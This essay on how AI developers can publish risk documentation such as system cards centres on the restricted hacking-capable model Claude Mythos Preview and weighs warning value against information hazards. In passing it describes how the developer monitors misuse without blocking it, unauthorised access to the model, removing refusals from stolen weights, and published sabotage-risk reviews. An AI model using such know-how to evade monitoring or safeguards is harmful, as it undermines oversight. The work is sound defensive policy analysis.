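Anthropic briefed government officials in the United States and Britain around the time of the April announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. But the Irish Times reported that some European regulators complained at the Washington meetings that they lacked information. EU authorities also struggled to get access. The new head of the European Banking Authority said his agency was still working out how to respond. Senior executives at a large bank and a financial infrastructure group in Europe had not been able to test the model, while JPMorgan, BNY and Morgan Stanley were already using it.

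A month later, at Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief leading finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos Preview had uncovered, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. Until then, the authorities that had not been briefed relied on public documents, the press and whatever better-informed colleagues would share.

Private access can also end abruptly. The US export order that suspended access to two Anthropic models in the summer disrupted the use of Mythos abroad. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, reported that British regulators sharpened their warnings afterwards. If such an order stops a foreign central bank from testing a model, the bank can still consult any system card it has already downloaded.

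Many of the people who must prepare are not regulators. Bailey noted that the financial system depends on energy companies, telecoms networks and outside technology suppliers. Few of these will receive a private briefing from an AI developer.

Legislators have a special reason to want public evidence, because part of their job is to judge whether regulators are doing enough. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that he could not disclose some of what the Bank knew about individual firms, and gave it an overall assessment instead. His reason was legitimate, but unless the committee could find evidence elsewhere, it had to rely on the body it was supposed to scrutinize.

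For most firms, such as a small bank or a water company, a short list of things to do is more useful than a 244-page card. A national agency can write that list from confidential information. Britain largely took this approach, and in June the Bank's industry group issued guidance to financial firms with the National Cyber Security Centre's support. But this approach requires a capable agency that the developer has chosen to brief. In a country without one, the public documents may be the only technical evidence anybody can use to write the guidance.

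### Whether the document is reliable enough to act on

In a system card, a developer assesses its own model. AISI's test of Mythos Preview is the best early check on Anthropic's account, and it supports the general claim that hacking ability has leapt. Besides leading on the 32-step attack, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

In AISI's test, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with some access to it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software.

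Readers who relied only on the first independent test would also have underestimated the model that customers received. AISI first tested an early version, which failed to complete a second simulated network with industrial equipment. It then tested a newer version, which completed the network in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic gave customers the newer version.

Critics nevertheless saw the episode as marketing. NewsX quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismissed the reaction as "BS from self-delusion", and reports similar doubts from the researcher Gary Marcus and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. The forum post *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Anthropic had a motive because it was heading for a stock market listing, and claims about a model that nobody could try would build excitement without risking disappointed users.

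Other complaints concern the evidence. Newport collects several in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, including one from Philo Groves, who noted that a much-discussed attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common security features disabled and built on findings from an earlier Anthropic model. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the card's seven pages on hacking lack both a baseline for comparison and the standard identifiers that security researchers use to track flaws.

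There are reasonable answers to part of this criticism. A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and Vickers (2026), in *Mythos And AI Hacking*, reported that most informed observers saw both marketing and responsibility in Anthropic's decision. The identifiers were missing partly because Anthropic was withholding details of flaws that nobody had yet repaired. The security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike also vouched for the value of such tools, though as Anthropic's partners they were not neutral.

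The complaint about the missing baseline is harder to answer. Security teams already use fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until something breaks, and the critic found no mention of them in the seven pages. A comparison with fuzzers would have helped officials see how much of the threat was new.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a large advance in exploiting known flaws, but the advance in finding them was much less certain. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also giving its partners free usage, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

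The evidence gave officials good reason to expect faster attacks on known flaws, and therefore to press firms to install patches sooner. It was weaker support for the claim that Mythos alone could find flaws everyone else had missed.

The likely direction of any bias also depends on what the company is describing. A company that sells security tools gains if buyers think its model is very good at hacking, so it may overstate that ability. But it has an incentive to understate how often the model misbehaves. A hacking test can't check claims about misbehavior, although outside reviews such as METR's can.

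### What a warning is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the outcomes of people's decisions. A report that would not change anyone's decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose a government agency must decide whether to prepare for attacks that use a new kind of AI model. In this example, with invented numbers, there is a 4% chance that the threat is real, in which case the agency would face a loss of 200. Preparing costs 10 and would prevent the entire loss. Without further information, doing nothing has an expected loss of 8 (4% of 200), which is less than 10, so the agency sensibly does nothing.

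Now suppose a developer publishes a report. Reports of this type flag 90% of real threats, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no threat. After a flag, the chance of a real threat rises from 4% to about 27%, and preparing becomes clearly worthwhile. Without a flag, it falls below 0.5%, and the agency can safely save its money. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Agency's choice | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
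|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, flagged | 3.6% | Prepare | 10 | 0.36 |
| Real threat, missed | 0.4% | Do nothing | 200 | 0.80 |
| No threat, false alarm | 9.6% | Prepare | 10 | 0.96 |
| No threat, no alarm | 86.4% | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 2.12 |

The report lowers the agency's expected cost from 8 to about 2.1, so it is worth about 5.9. Nearly three in four of the report's alarms are false, but acting on every alarm is still worthwhile because preparing costs so much less than the loss.

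In the same example, if developers hyped their models so much that half of the harmless ones triggered an alarm, the report would be worth only about 2. At a false-alarm rate above roughly 71%, it would be worth nothing, because the agency would do just as well to ignore it. A warning that arrives too late for anyone to prepare is also worthless, even if it is perfectly accurate.

The agency in the example starts from complete ignorance, but officials in 2026 had press coverage and AISI's published tests. Suppose the agency already follows news reports that catch 90% of real threats but raise false alarms half the time. Its expected loss before reading the developer's report is then about 6. Reading the report would reduce that loss by about 3.8, compared with 5.9 if the agency had no news reports.

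Among agencies, publishing the report informs only those that don't already hold a confidential copy. If ten agencies each face the decision in the first version of the example, and the developer has fully briefed four of them, publication is worth six times 5.9, or about 35. If the developer had briefed all ten, publication would have no value of this kind. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, and in April 2026 the argument was stronger for European regulators than for the Bank of England.

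Public readers can also improve the document, which helps even agencies that have a private copy. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation it had wrongly attributed to the model. It also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Eleos cannot check how its work is described in a filing that only a regulator sees.

Independent readers also disagree in useful ways. The commentator Zvi's *Claude Mythos* reads the card closely and concludes that a general release would have caused chaos, while flyingpenguin finds the same card's central claim unsupported. A regulator with a confidential filing would have to come up with both readings alone. If such scrutiny pushed developers to cut their false alarms from 50% to 10%, the gain in the example would be almost 4 for every agency that relied on the report, whether or not it had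 been briefed.

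## How risk documentation could help attackers or competitors

Anyone can read a public system card, including people the developer turned away as customers. A developer that restricts a model because it could help attackers therefore has to consider whether the card could help them too.

Uplift is an increase in someone's ability to cause harm. A model gives uplift when, for example, it writes a working attack for someone who could not have written one. Restricting access to the model limits this uplift. A public document also gives uplift if readers learn something from it that makes an attack easier, and restricting access to the model does not prevent that.

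There is better evidence on the risks of giving people access to models than on the risks of publishing documents about them. The risk of malicious use rises as more people get fuller access to a model and its components, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, which drew on a survey, interviews and meetings with AI developers and researchers. Kembery and colleagues warned that information about a model can also add risk. For instance, publishing a powerful model's internal reasoning might make the model easier to jailbreak. But they found little data on how large such risks are.

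### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of its categories apply to AI documents. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Pointing out information that is already public can be an attention hazard. Attackers have many options and do not know which are best, so a document that singles out the most promising ones saves them a long search.

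System cards rarely contain dangerous data, but they can easily create idea and attention hazards. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, it also told hostile readers that using AI to look for flaws was worth the effort.

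Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release has already drawn attention to the model, even if no card is published. A card should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the hazard that the announcement created.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out how to judge whether publishing AI research reduces or increases misuse. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether an effective defense exists and how hard it would be to get people to adopt it.

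Attackers gain most when they have enough skill to apply published knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A government hacking unit may already know most of what a card contains, and a novice may be unable to use it. Who gains also depends on the type of information, since ready-made code mainly helps less skilled attackers, whereas a new scientific insight helps experts who were close to finding it.

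Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are much harder to change than software.

This conclusion applies only partly to system cards. Shevlane and Dafoe were considering research that could include code and trained models, which system cards normally leave out. The main danger from Mythos Preview is also to software, which people can repair. But their argument against the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing applies fully. They rejected it because every researcher could give that excuse, and suggested asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

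### Which contents are hazardous

The hazard varies so much within a single card that it makes more sense to assess each part separately. The table lists the parts roughly from least to most useful to attackers.

| Content | Who could gain | What they would still lack | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline capability results | Attackers deciding whether AI is worth using; rivals deciding what to build | The model and the means to build one | Warning of what is coming |
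| Training methods | Mostly rival developers | Computing power, data and staff | Evidence of why the model improved and what it may have learned |
| Test methods | People trying to get dangerous help from other models | A sufficiently capable model | The ability to judge and repeat the tests |
| Worked dangerous tasks | Attackers with some training | Materials, equipment and practical skill | A concrete sense of how hard the test was |
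| Weaknesses in safeguards | Dishonest customers; people with stolen access | Access to the model or a close relative | A basis for judging whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Unpatched software vulnerabilities | Competent hackers | Sometimes only a working attack | Little before a patch exists, unless they can switch the software off |

The closest published ranking of how widely to share such information, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, covers only biology tests. It draws on expert discussions at the Forum, an industry group of AI developers. It recommends publishing the research question, general method and main findings, sharing full threat models and detailed methods only among trusted experts, and restricting specific model vulnerabilities and training data even further. The Forum's members have commercial reasons for some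 of this caution, and the brief cites proprietary concerns as well as misuse.

Publishing **headline results** usually carries little risk. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that biology experts found the model good at combining published knowledge, but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones and prone to making experiments too complicated. A hostile reader learns roughly how useful the model would be, and some of these findings would discourage them.

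Test results can affect how much is safe to publish. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer concludes that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has the ability, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. Many restricted models have such abilities, so the argument for withholding details is strongest for models that outsiders cannot test.

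**Test methods** are more contested. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe how they got the best performance out of a model. Without this description, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. But the same techniques could help someone get dangerous answers from another model, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum would share them only with trusted experts, though it acknowledges that many experts want them published.

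How much a published method helps attackers depends on how original it is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), the technical post that accompanied the Mythos Preview card, describes giving the model a program with its source code, asking it to find a vulnerability, and running many copies in parallel on different files. Attackers could do the same with any capable model, but many would have thought of it themselves. A specialized technique that greatly improved a mediocre biology model would be more dangerous to publish.

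The risk of publishing **worked dangerous tasks** (hazardous test questions with full answers) outweighs the benefit to readers. A sample question helps readers judge how hard a test is, but they rarely need the full answer. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, and readers can still see how much expertise the question demands. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against demonstrating in practice that a weakness could lead to a biological threat, because a demonstration may be more hazardous than a theory. A complete, correct answer goes part of the way toward such a demonstration. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, but there might be no quick defense against a successful attack. Publishing a worked biological task could therefore be worse than publishing an unpatched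 software flaw, even though fewer people could use it.

Weaknesses in safeguards interest both attackers and the public. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, acknowledges the concern that too much detail could give attackers a "roadmap". It recommends publishing the system's design and general hazards but keeping filter thresholds and ways to bypass the defenses private.

Details that could help attackers are sometimes hard to separate from details policymakers need. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview card that it monitored three categories of possible hacking misuse but did not block the exchanges its monitors flagged, so that trusted defenders could work freely. Someone with stolen access could learn from this that Anthropic might notice an attack but would not automatically stop it. Policymakers needed the same information to understand how heavily the model's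 safety depended on vetting customers.

**Unpatched vulnerabilities** are the clearest case for withholding information. When Anthropic published its findings, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues withheld their details.

Small open models have reproduced analyses that Anthropic published, which suggests how much such details could help. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reports that all eight models it tested, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post, points out that the models had been told where to look and what kind of bug to look for.

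Even a short description of an unpatched flaw could be hazardous, because someone who knows the flaw's location and type could probably work out much of the rest with a cheap model.

However, attackers may not need the description. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanning program using similarly small models detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs without being told where to look. If this works widely, attackers could find many flaws themselves, and publication would help them less. Some technical barriers remain. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the engineer who committed the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998 described a bug-hunting workflow that ran on GLM 5.1, hosted on its developer's chips, but not on a smaller model the engineer tried.

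### What rival developers could learn

Bostrom also described competitiveness hazards, in which information strengthens a rival without anyone intending harm. Training methods are the most obvious example.

Mythos Preview improved faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, which raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic concluded from interviews with the people involved that human researchers were responsible. It called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive". Outside reviewers received more information, but other readers had to take an important safety conclusion partly on trust so that Anthropic could protect its research.

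According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), disclosing training data helps evaluators work out which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but it also creates risks for security and intellectual property. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They conclude that public transparency is not enough and that independent auditors should also examine the private evidence.

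Rivals can also learn from risk documentation that a result is possible. OpenAI, the leading rival, seems not to have needed this information. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies. Developers further behind may have learned more, but they would have learned most of it from the announcement alone.

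Documentation that helps a rival can also benefit the public, for example when the rival copies a better safety test. McCaslin and colleagues give learning between organizations as one reason for detailed reporting. But if a rival copies a training advance, dangerous abilities may spread sooner, perhaps to a company that would release them without restrictions. Lost profit alone is a weak reason to withhold evidence about a serious risk from the public, so developers should distinguish passages they withhold for safety from those they withhold for commercial reasons.

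### Whether restricting the model makes its documentation safer

Restricting access to a model makes some details about it safer to publish. For example, a description of a jailbreak is useless to someone who can't reach the model or a similar one. But restriction doesn't reduce the risk of publishing information that attackers can use without the model, such as an unpatched browser flaw it found or a laboratory procedure that would help someone build a weapon.

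Even for information about the model itself, the argument depends on the restriction working. Mythos Preview's restriction reportedly failed on the first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, had gained access. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks.

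Nothing in this account suggests that the system card helped the group get in, but once inside, its members could have used the card to learn what the model did best and how Anthropic monitored it. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, also noted the reported access through an outside vendor.

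Theft of the model's weights would be more serious. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. A card's description of that monitoring would hardly matter to a thief, but its capability results would help them decide whether the model was worth stealing.

When a restricted model has a public counterpart, as Claude Mythos 5 does in Claude Fable 5, a weakness the developer described in one might also exist in the other. An attacker who read about it could then test it on the public model.

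Access restrictions also loosen over time, while old documents stay online. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's Claude Security product and would soon be in its partners' tools. A hostile reader who saved the April card could also download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Developers should therefore write a restricted model's card assuming that readers will eventually have a similar model.

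There appears to be no publicly documented case of a system card helping an attacker, for either a restricted or a public model. This is only weak reassurance, because attackers rarely reveal what they have read, developers remove the most dangerous material before publication, and cards for restricted models have existed only since April 2026. The nearest example is AISLE's experiment, but the researchers were not attackers, and they worked from flaws that Anthropic had publicized in its announcement.

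### The debate over software vulnerabilities

Security researchers have long argued over whether publishing software flaws helps attackers or defenders. Under a common compromise, the researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes it later. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details behind their withheld findings once this process ended, no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw.

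Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software flaws often favors defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy gives limited protection.

These conditions don't hold everywhere. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to replace the whole master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Openness was normal in computer security, but locks are much harder to update than software.

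AI developers borrowed the language of computer security early on, when OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics borrowed the field's arguments too. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that such arguments do not automatically apply to AI, because they assume that a fix is available.

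A system card can describe both kinds of weakness. If a filter misses a certain phrasing, the developer may be able to fix it quickly on its own servers, much like a software flaw. If the weakness comes from how language models work in general, there may be no complete fix, and publishing the details is like publishing the master-key method. In either case, the developer can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

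AI also makes it riskier to disclose software flaws, even after a patch exists, because it speeds up attacks. A patch reveals where the flaw was, and attackers can use that information against anyone who has not installed the patch. Fortune (2026) reported that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed.

Carlini and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. They point out that people once worried fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster, and fuzzers did, but they also became essential to defense. They expect powerful AI models to follow the same path, though they concede that attackers could have the advantage at first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises a different concern about the transition, which is that a single company is deciding whose infrastructure gets protected first.

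### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute over dangerous biology research began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar conclusions to Fouchier's.

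Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government asked an advisory board on biosecurity to review them. In December the board voted unanimously against full publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board judged that the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring bird flu did not justify the risk of misuse. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no legal power to enforce this, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need should still receive the details.

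Fouchier wanted to publish in full. In *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, his main argument is that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to watch for so they could stamp out dangerous outbreaks. He also thought terrorists had much easier options. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its recommendation, and the journals published them in full that year.

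By the time the board met, Fouchier had already said publicly that the experiment worked, and had called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Redacting the papers could reduce the data hazard, but it was too late to prevent the idea hazard or the attention hazard. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview had a similar effect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which used H5N1 as one of its cases, recommended anticipating such hazards before research begins. For an AI developer, this would mean deciding before a dangerous test what to disclose about it.

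Deciding what to leave out is usually easier for a system card than it was for the H5N1 papers. The mutations that could help someone make the virus were also the ones Fouchier wanted monitoring teams to know about, so removing them would have made the virus harder to make but also harder to detect. A system card can usually explain what a model can do and how well its safeguards work without giving instructions for an attack. Lewis and colleagues also recommended disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. Developers can often do this in a system card by removing a few details that defenders hardly need.

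### Estimating the harm

The harm from publishing a document can be written as a simple formula:

**Expected added harm = capable hostile readers × increase in each one's chance of success × loss**

Suppose five capable attackers read a system card, and a successful attack causes a loss of 200. If the card raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected added harm is 5 × 0.001 × 200, or 1. If it raises each chance by 1 percentage point, the expected added harm is 10.

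In the earlier example of a government agency deciding whether to prepare, a developer's report was worth about 5.9. The harm from publishing it would cancel that benefit if publication raised each attacker's chance of success by about 0.6 percentage points. These numbers are all invented and illustrate only that a small difference in how much publication helps attackers could decide whether it does more good than harm.

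The first term should include only readers whom the document could help. Experts who already know everything in it and novices who cannot use it add nothing to the expected harm. A developer can also apply the formula to each passage separately. A headline score might barely increase an attacker's chances, while the location of an unpatched flaw might increase them by several percentage points.

The benefit can vary just as much. With the six unbriefed agencies from the earlier example, the total benefit would be about 35, which would raise the break-even increase to about 3.5 percentage points. But if one successful attack could harm many agencies at once, the loss would also be larger, and the break-even increase would fall again.

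Nobody has measured well how much risk documentation increases attackers' chances of success. Researchers measure uplift from models by comparing how people perform on a task with and without AI help, and Anthropic reported such trials in the Mythos Preview card. In principle, researchers could test a card the same way, by giving it to one group and not to another.

The card's effect might be too small to detect in practice. If 5% of participants succeeded without the card and 5.6% succeeded with it, a conventional trial would need roughly 22,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Developers will probably have to rely on experts to judge what each passage would let a hostile reader do that they could not do without it.

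## Ways to disclose risk while withholding dangerous detail

A developer that finds a dangerous passage in a draft system card can still publish the rest. It can cut the passage, move it to a confidential file, hold it back until the danger has passed, or publish a digital fingerprint of it. It can also let an outside reviewer read the full text and report on it. A developer can also misuse any of these methods to hide bad news.

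### Redaction with stated reasons

Redaction means removing passages from a document before publishing it. The developer should first write the complete report, so that its staff reach their conclusion using all the evidence. It then marks the dangerous passages, cuts as little as it can, and notes the reason at each cut.

Anthropic used notes to mark redactions in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. In the part that argues from experience with earlier models, a footnote reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection." Readers can tell where text was cut and that the reason was commercial, but not how much is missing or whether it would strengthen or weaken the argument. Anthropic made the full text available to its technical staff, including an internal stress-testing team, and promised it to some outside reviewers. It planned to ask all the reviewers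 whether the cuts were appropriate.

Section 3.5 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the company's rules for redacting risk reports. Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic aims to redact as little as possible. It may redact to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. Trade secrets therefore have the same standing as information that could help attackers. Anthropic applied a stricter test in the Mythos Preview update, where it cut commercial material only if the public benefit did not justify revealing it.

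Anthropic has amended the policy several times since February. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes, so the February wording shows the general approach but may differ from the current rule.

A developer can abuse redaction by labeling an embarrassing passage as dangerous. It can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, so the number of redactions doesn't show how much was withheld. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR, its outside reviewer, to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarized the results, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

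METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can tell from such a statement whether redactions affected the conclusions, which they can't learn from a footnote about intellectual property.

### A public summary with a confidential file

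The developer can write two documents, a short one for the public and a full one for a regulator or a few trusted experts. This suits results from biological and chemical tests, where redacting a full report line by line might leave little worth reading.

The two published guides to reporting such tests disagree about detailed methods. The STREAM standard recommends that developers describe them, while the Frontier Model Forum would share them only with trusted experts. A developer could follow much of both guides by dividing the material between two documents. The table shows how this might work for an invented test.

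| Part of the report | Public summary | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Can the model help a trained biologist fix failed laboratory work? | The full threat scenario |
| Questions | 50 questions, with one harmless sample | Every question and answer |
| Method | Ten attempts per question, using a version of the model without refusals | The prompts and tools that raised the score |
| Result | 62% correct | Results for each question |
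| Conclusion | The risk rating and the reasons for it | Specific weaknesses in the safeguards |

Readers of the summary cannot judge the test questions for themselves, so an average score can mislead them. Suppose the model correctly answered 22 of 40 routine questions and 9 of the 10 most dangerous questions, for a total of 31 out of 50, or 62%. A summary that gave only the total would be accurate, but it would hide the 90% score on the most dangerous questions. The developer could correct this by adding that the model did much better on the most dangerous questions, without naming their topics.

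*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

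A factor of two matters because in February Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

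Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. Anthropic could have stated that uncertainty in a few words without telling rivals anything about how to train a model.

### Delayed publication

A developer can publish the safe part of a document immediately and set a date or event for releasing the rest. This works well for software flaws, because a patch eventually removes most of the danger. Under Anthropic's 135-day limit for Mythos Preview's findings, the details of a flaw reported on April 7 would have been due by August 20.

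Commercial secrets lose value over time, so a developer that redacts a training method today could often release it a year later. But a laboratory procedure that could help someone make a weapon may never become safe to publish.

Delaying disclosure leaves readers less time to prepare. If Anthropic had held the Mythos Preview card back for three months, anyone relying on it would have had about four months' notice of a comparable downloadable model instead of seven. Developers should publish headline results immediately, even if some supporting detail has to wait.

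Developers can most easily abuse delayed publication by never setting a date. OpenAI promised a GPT-5.6-Cyber card "at a later date", which gave outsiders no deadline to hold the company to. Even a fixed deadline does little if the developer can quietly extend it. The developer should have to publish by the deadline or publicly explain why it needs longer.

### Cryptographic commitments

Anthropic published hashes, which are fingerprints of this kind, for many of Mythos Preview's unpatched findings. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. The formula that computes the fingerprint is called a hash function. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find two texts that share one.

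SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces strings of 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the string begins d7a8fbb3. With a period at the end of the sentence, it begins ef537f25.

An invented example shows how researchers can use a fingerprint for an unpatched flaw:

1. On April 7, researchers write a report on a flaw in a web server and add a long random string to the end.
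2. They publish the fingerprint of the whole text and send the report privately to the server's maker.
3. In June, the maker releases a patch.
4. The researchers publish the report, including the random string.
5. Anyone can now compute the report's fingerprint and compare it with the one from April. If the two match, the researchers had written exactly this text by April 7.

The random string protects short or predictable reports. Suppose an attacker guesses that the report follows a standard form and names one of 1,000 files, one of 5,000 lines and one of 20 types of flaw. That leaves 100 million possible reports, and an ordinary computer could compute all their fingerprints within minutes and find the match. A 128-bit random string multiplies the possibilities by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, making them far too many to search.

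Readers learn nothing about the text's contents until the developer releases it, so the fingerprint doesn't help an official decide what to do in the meantime. Even after release, a match proves only that the text existed when the fingerprint was published, so somebody still has to check whether the flaw was real.

A developer could also publish many fingerprints and release only the texts that make it look good. For example, it could fingerprint two forecasts, one that its next model will be dangerous and one that it will not, then reveal only the correct one. Readers can guard against this by counting the fingerprints whose texts never appear. The developer can help by announcing beforehand what each fingerprint covers and when it will release the text.

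A developer could also make a redacted risk report more trustworthy by publishing a fingerprint of the full report alongside it. A regulator that obtained the full report two years later could then check that nobody had edited it since. If each redacted passage had its own fingerprint and random string, the developer could release one passage when it became safe and keep the others confidential.

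### Outside review of the unredacted text

A reviewer who reads the full report can tell the public whether the withheld parts change the conclusion. METR has done this for Anthropic since at least October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also received non-public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

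Section 3.6 of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy describes a fuller procedure. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. The reviewer receives everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days.

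The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, notes any disagreements with it, and suggests how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. The reviewer also judges whether the stated reasons for the redactions are good, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the disagreements depend on material the public cannot read. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic.

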